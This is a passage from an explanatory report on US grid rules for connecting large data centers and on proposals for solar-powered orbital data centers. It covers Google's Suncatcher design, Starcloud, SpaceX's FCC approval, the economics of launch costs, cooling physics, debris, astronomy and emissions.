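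The Southwest Power Pool, whose territory includes Kansas City, already has such a service. A large customer that accepts interruptions can use the transmission system for up to seven years while upgrades are under way. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) adds that the operator's study process is meant to support connection decisions within 90 days.

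PJM proposed letting new data centers connect without bringing new power supply if they agreed to lose power first in a shortage, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026). FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). According to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), the decision left the issue largely to the states.

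FERC ordered PJM to create interim and non-firm transmission services that let data centers next to power plants connect sooner if they accept interruptions. These data centers may also avoid some upgrades, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. FERC has since set rates and terms for the services, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC addresses arguments on rehearing and requires additional PJM tariff revisions* (2026).

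The grid operators filed their answers to the June orders on November 16. PJM proposed studying requests from large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). Other operators focused on flexible demand, clearer costs and rules for data centers that bring their own capacity.

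A council in PJM's territory that is writing permanent rules this winter can't assume that a new data center will have to cut its power use at peak times. It can require the developer to sign an agreement with the utility before final site approval, as Phoenix did with Aligned, and ask what cuts, if any, the agreement requires.

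## Putting data centers in orbit

An orbital data center is a group of solar-powered satellites that carry computers and exchange data with the ground by radio or laser. It needs no zoning permit and takes no water or electricity from a town. On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio frequencies, approved a plan by Elon Musk's company SpaceX for up to a million such satellites. But launch prices would have to fall by more than 90 percent for orbital data centers to compete, and the satellites planned for the next year or two are tiny compared with the data centers companies are building on the ground.

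### Who is promoting the idea

As the midterm results came in, Musk posted, "Data centers in space looking pretty appealing right now." Heatmap News' *The People Who Want Data Centers … in Space!* (2026) calls the post self-serving but says he may have a point, since 71 percent of people in Heatmap's latest poll opposed a data center near them.

SpaceX would launch the satellites and sell the computing, but it also has a large business on the ground. In February it acquired xAI, whose Memphis data centers led to that city's pause, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company's AI revenue, which includes leasing out computers, reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter. Limits on new data centers could let SpaceX charge more for the use of its existing ones.

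Satellite executives discussed the election at a trade show in New Orleans on November 18. Rick Ward, founder of the Florida startup OrbitsEdge, said a data center can be worth a lot to the country but only a little to the town that hosts it, which makes local support hard to win. *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026) reports that OrbitsEdge is developing small computers to fly on other companies' satellites. One design draws 10 watts, so ten million of them would draw as much power as a 100 MW data center.

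Ward said builders can't start with gigawatt data centers. He expects the first customers to be defense agencies and others that want to analyze satellite images in orbit instead of sending every image to the ground. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) treats this use as the first of three stages. The last is full data centers in space, the only stage that would replace a data center campus in a town.

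*Data centers in space* (Giella, 2026) reports that Karen Howard of the Government Accountability Office, which has no commercial stake in the technology, expects orbital data centers large enough to replace big ones on the ground to arrive in the mid-2030s. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, is more optimistic and sees space as the natural place for computing. SpaceWar noted in May that the optimistic case for SpaceX's shares depends on several uncertain developments happening together, including large-scale deployment starting in 2028.

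### How an orbital data center would work

*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Project Suncatcher, the most detailed public design for an orbital data center. Its satellites would fly about 650 km up in a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night so that the Sun almost always shines on the panels. Earth's bulge at the equator rotates the plane of the orbit once a year, which keeps it facing the Sun. A panel there can collect up to eight times as much energy a year as one on the ground at middle latitudes. At the efficiency the study assumes, generating 1 MW takes about 3,700 square meters of panels.

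The panels power AI chips, which have to exchange data constantly when they work together on a large model. Google wants laser links between satellites that carry about 10 terabits per second, a hundred times as much as the fastest commercial links. A laser beam spreads out as it travels, so halving the distance quadruples the power that arrives. The design therefore packs 81 satellites into a cluster 2 km across, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. In a bench test, Google's equipment carried 1.6 terabits per second, counting both directions.

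Nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat. Space has no air or water to carry the heat away, so a satellite can only radiate it. Each square meter of a surface radiates power, in watts, equal to its emissivity (how well it radiates, from 0 to 1) × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × its temperature in kelvins to the fourth power. At 300 K, or 27°C, and an emissivity of 0.9, that is about 413 watts. Getting rid of 1 MW would take about 2,400 square meters of radiator, or 1,200 if both sides radiate. Saxena gives 13,000 square feet per megawatt, which is the two-sided figure. At that rate, a 1,000 MW campus would need about 300 acres of radiator.

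Those area estimates leave out heat that the radiator absorbs from the Sun and Earth. If it absorbed 100 watts per square meter, the one-sided area would rise to about 3,200 square meters. Running the radiator at 330 K would cut the original area by about a third, but the chips would also have to run hotter.

Weight matters a great deal because rockets have to lift all of this equipment, and then its replacements when it wears out, which the study assumes happens after five years. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes reducing the weight by combining the panels, chips and radiators, and connecting them with short copper cables instead of lasers.

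### Where the projects stand

| Project | Latest known step | Next step | Cost target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Suncatcher | Design study and ground tests | Two prototype satellites, planned for early 2027 | Launch at $200 per kilogram, possibly by about 2035 |
| Starcloud | One satellite launched in November 2025 | 200-kilowatt satellite, planned for October 2026 | Power at about $0.05 per kilowatt-hour |
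| SpaceX's Starmind | FCC approval on November 25, 2026 | Deployment from 2028, on SpaceX's timetable | Launch at $200 per kilogram, a threshold SpaceX has cited |

The most powerful AI chip sent into orbit so far is the startup Starcloud's Nvidia H100, which draws at most about 700 watts. In December 2025, Starcloud became the first company to run a large language model in space, according to The Next Web. The company had raised $170 million by March 2026. Starcloud and SpaceX depend on each other to some extent. Carroll of Converge Digest reported in May that Starcloud plans to use SpaceX's laser links, and SpaceX's prospectus lists an article by Starcloud's chief executive among its sources of market data.

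SpaceX's plan is far larger. Its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a March filing with the FCC, describes a possible layout of 998,240 satellites. Half would fly in near-polar orbits like Suncatcher's. The other half would pass through Earth's shadow for up to about 35 minutes on every orbit, so they would need to carry batteries or slow their computers. Amazon, which is building a rival satellite network, told the FCC that the plan was speculative.

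The FCC's approval doesn't guarantee that SpaceX will carry out the plan. The company must deploy one satellite by November 2033, 10 percent of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* reports that the authorization doesn't specify whether SpaceX must launch all one million. The two accounts may differ because operators that miss FCC deadlines normally lose the right to launch the remaining satellites. The FCC also deferred part of the application, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital* (2026). SpaceX must report twice a year how many satellites it has deployed, which will let outsiders check its progress.

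SpaceX told investors in April that its orbital data centers rely on unproven technology and may never be commercially viable, according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). Securities law requires such warnings, and they help protect companies from lawsuits, so this one does not mean SpaceX expects the project to fail.

### What launch would have to cost

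Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put the current launch price at $3,600 per kilogram on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. They compared the cost of launching a satellite with what a ground data center spends on electricity to see when orbit might compete. A recent Starlink internet satellite weighs 575 kg and can generate an estimated 28 kilowatts, so launching it costs about $14,700 per kilowatt per year over a five-year life. If the launch price were $200 per kilogram, that cost would fall to $810, which is within the $570 to $3,000 that American data centers pay for power.

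This comparison makes orbit look cheaper than it would be, because it leaves out the cost of building the satellites. The study is explicitly not a full economic analysis. At the Starlink satellite's weight per kilowatt, 100 MW of satellites would weigh about 2,050 metric tons. Launching them would cost $7.4 billion today, or about $410 million at $200 per kilogram. A 100 MW building on the ground would cost around $850 million without its computers, at the rate Flexential is paying in Parker, and it should last for decades. The satellite operator would have to pay for launch again every five years.

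Starcloud's target is harder to reach. Power at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour costs $438 per kilowatt per year. If Starcloud's satellites weighed as much per kilowatt as Starlink's, launch costs of about $107 per kilogram would use up that entire budget. Starcloud would need much lighter or longer-lasting satellites, or even cheaper launches.

Google forecasts that launch prices will reach $200 per kilogram by about 2035, assuming they keep falling by about 20 percent each time the total mass SpaceX has launched doubles. From the Falcon Heavy's price of $1,800 per kilogram, that would take nearly ten doublings, or about 1,800 flights of Starship, SpaceX's planned fully reusable rocket. SpaceX would have to average 180 flights a year for ten years. According to the study, the result depends heavily on the starting point. SpaceX could reach $200 per kilogram earlier than its rivals because it pays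 only its own launch costs, while they pay the prices it charges.

The company's long-term goal of adding 100,000 MW a year would take about 10,000 Starship flights a year, or 28 a day, if the satellites weighed as much per kilowatt as Starlink's. Launches were in short supply in the autumn of 2026. Saxena reports that a Vulcan rocket failed on November 15, destroying 40 Amazon satellites, and that SpaceX had paused Falcon 9 launches from Florida for at least six weeks to make room for Starship. Paying data centers on the ground to use less power at peak times would ease the strain on the grid much more cheaply.

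### Objections and replies

Google tested its chips in a proton beam. The memory began to show irregularities at almost three times the radiation dose expected over five years in orbit, but accumulated radiation caused no permanent failures at up to 20 times the expected dose. Temporary errors are a bigger problem. At the measured rate, each chip would make about nine undetected errors a year. That is probably acceptable for answering users' questions, but a training run on 10,000 chips would have about ten errors an hour, and the effect on training needs more research, according to the study.

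*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) points out that data centers on Earth are built around human maintenance. Google's simplest solution for failures in orbit is to launch spare chips, which adds weight. Ward argues that hardware with few moving parts can run for decades, but that doesn't fit the five-year lifespans in Google's study, and AI chips become outdated quickly anyway.

**Debris.** SpaceX would crowd its satellites into narrow bands, where they would cross each other's paths at several kilometers a second. This makes it a weak defense to say, as SpaceX does, that they would occupy only 0.005 percent of the space between 500 and 2,000 km up. Its safety record is a better defense, since it operates more than 10,000 satellites and reports only one dead in orbit. But if 1 percent of a million satellites failed, 10,000 would be dead. About half would fly near 1,000 km, where a dead satellite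 can stay up for centuries. SpaceX plans to deploy satellites at low altitudes first to catch faults, and the FCC (2026) adopted rules in July that require operators to share tracking data.

**Astronomy.** The American Astronomical Society said the FCC's decision left it "disheartened and dismayed." *Astronomers Warn SpaceX's Orbital Data Centers Could Threaten Night Sky* (Keith, 2026) reports astronomers' warnings that the satellites could disrupt research. *Space data centers could end stargazing as we know it* (Novelly, 2026) describes a report with a similar warning about the public's view of the night sky. In CBS News' *Would filling space with orbital data centers ruin the night sky?*, one expert said people would see the satellites from every backyard. SpaceX aims to make them too faint for most people to see, but nobody seems able to enforce that goal, since the FCC says astronomy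 is outside its jurisdiction. Telescopes that detect heat could also pick up the satellites' radiators, and there is no widely accepted limit on this interference.

**Emissions.** A Starship flight burns very roughly 1,000 metric tons of methane, which produces about 2,700 tons of carbon dioxide. Launching about 100 MW of data center capacity would take ten flights and emit about 27,000 tons, while a gas-powered data center of that size emits around 350,000 tons every year. Lower carbon emissions are therefore one of the better arguments for orbit, even after counting those from making the satellites.

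Scientists know less about what happens when satellites burn up in the atmosphere. If a million satellites each lasted five years and then burned up, about 550 would burn up every day. *Billionaires want data centers in space* (Hiar, 2026) reported in July that environmental groups wanted a federal review before any approvals. SpaceX replied that federal environmental law doesn't cover activity in space and that other agencies already review launches. The first argument is less convincing for re-entry, which also affects the air above the United States. SpaceX has promised to study those effects and to start with far fewer satellites.

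### Whether orbit could matter before the pauses end

Nearly all the local pauses in force in late 2026 will end by mid-2028 unless councils extend them. Starcloud's planned satellite would add 0.2 MW. SemiAnalysis expects companies to add 38,000 MW on the ground in 2027, which is about 0.2 MW every three minutes.

Even a very fast start by SpaceX wouldn't change this much. Launching 1,000 MW of data centers in 2028 would take about 100 Starship flights if they weighed as much per kilowatt as Starlink satellites, and that capacity would be less than 3 percent of what is due on the ground in 2027. Google is working on Suncatcher, but it is also one of five companies that expect to spend more than $700 billion on American data centers in 2026, according to *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (Levy, 2026). Even Lochbuie's five-year pause ends in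 2031, several years before Howard expects orbital data centers to be able to replace large ones on the ground.
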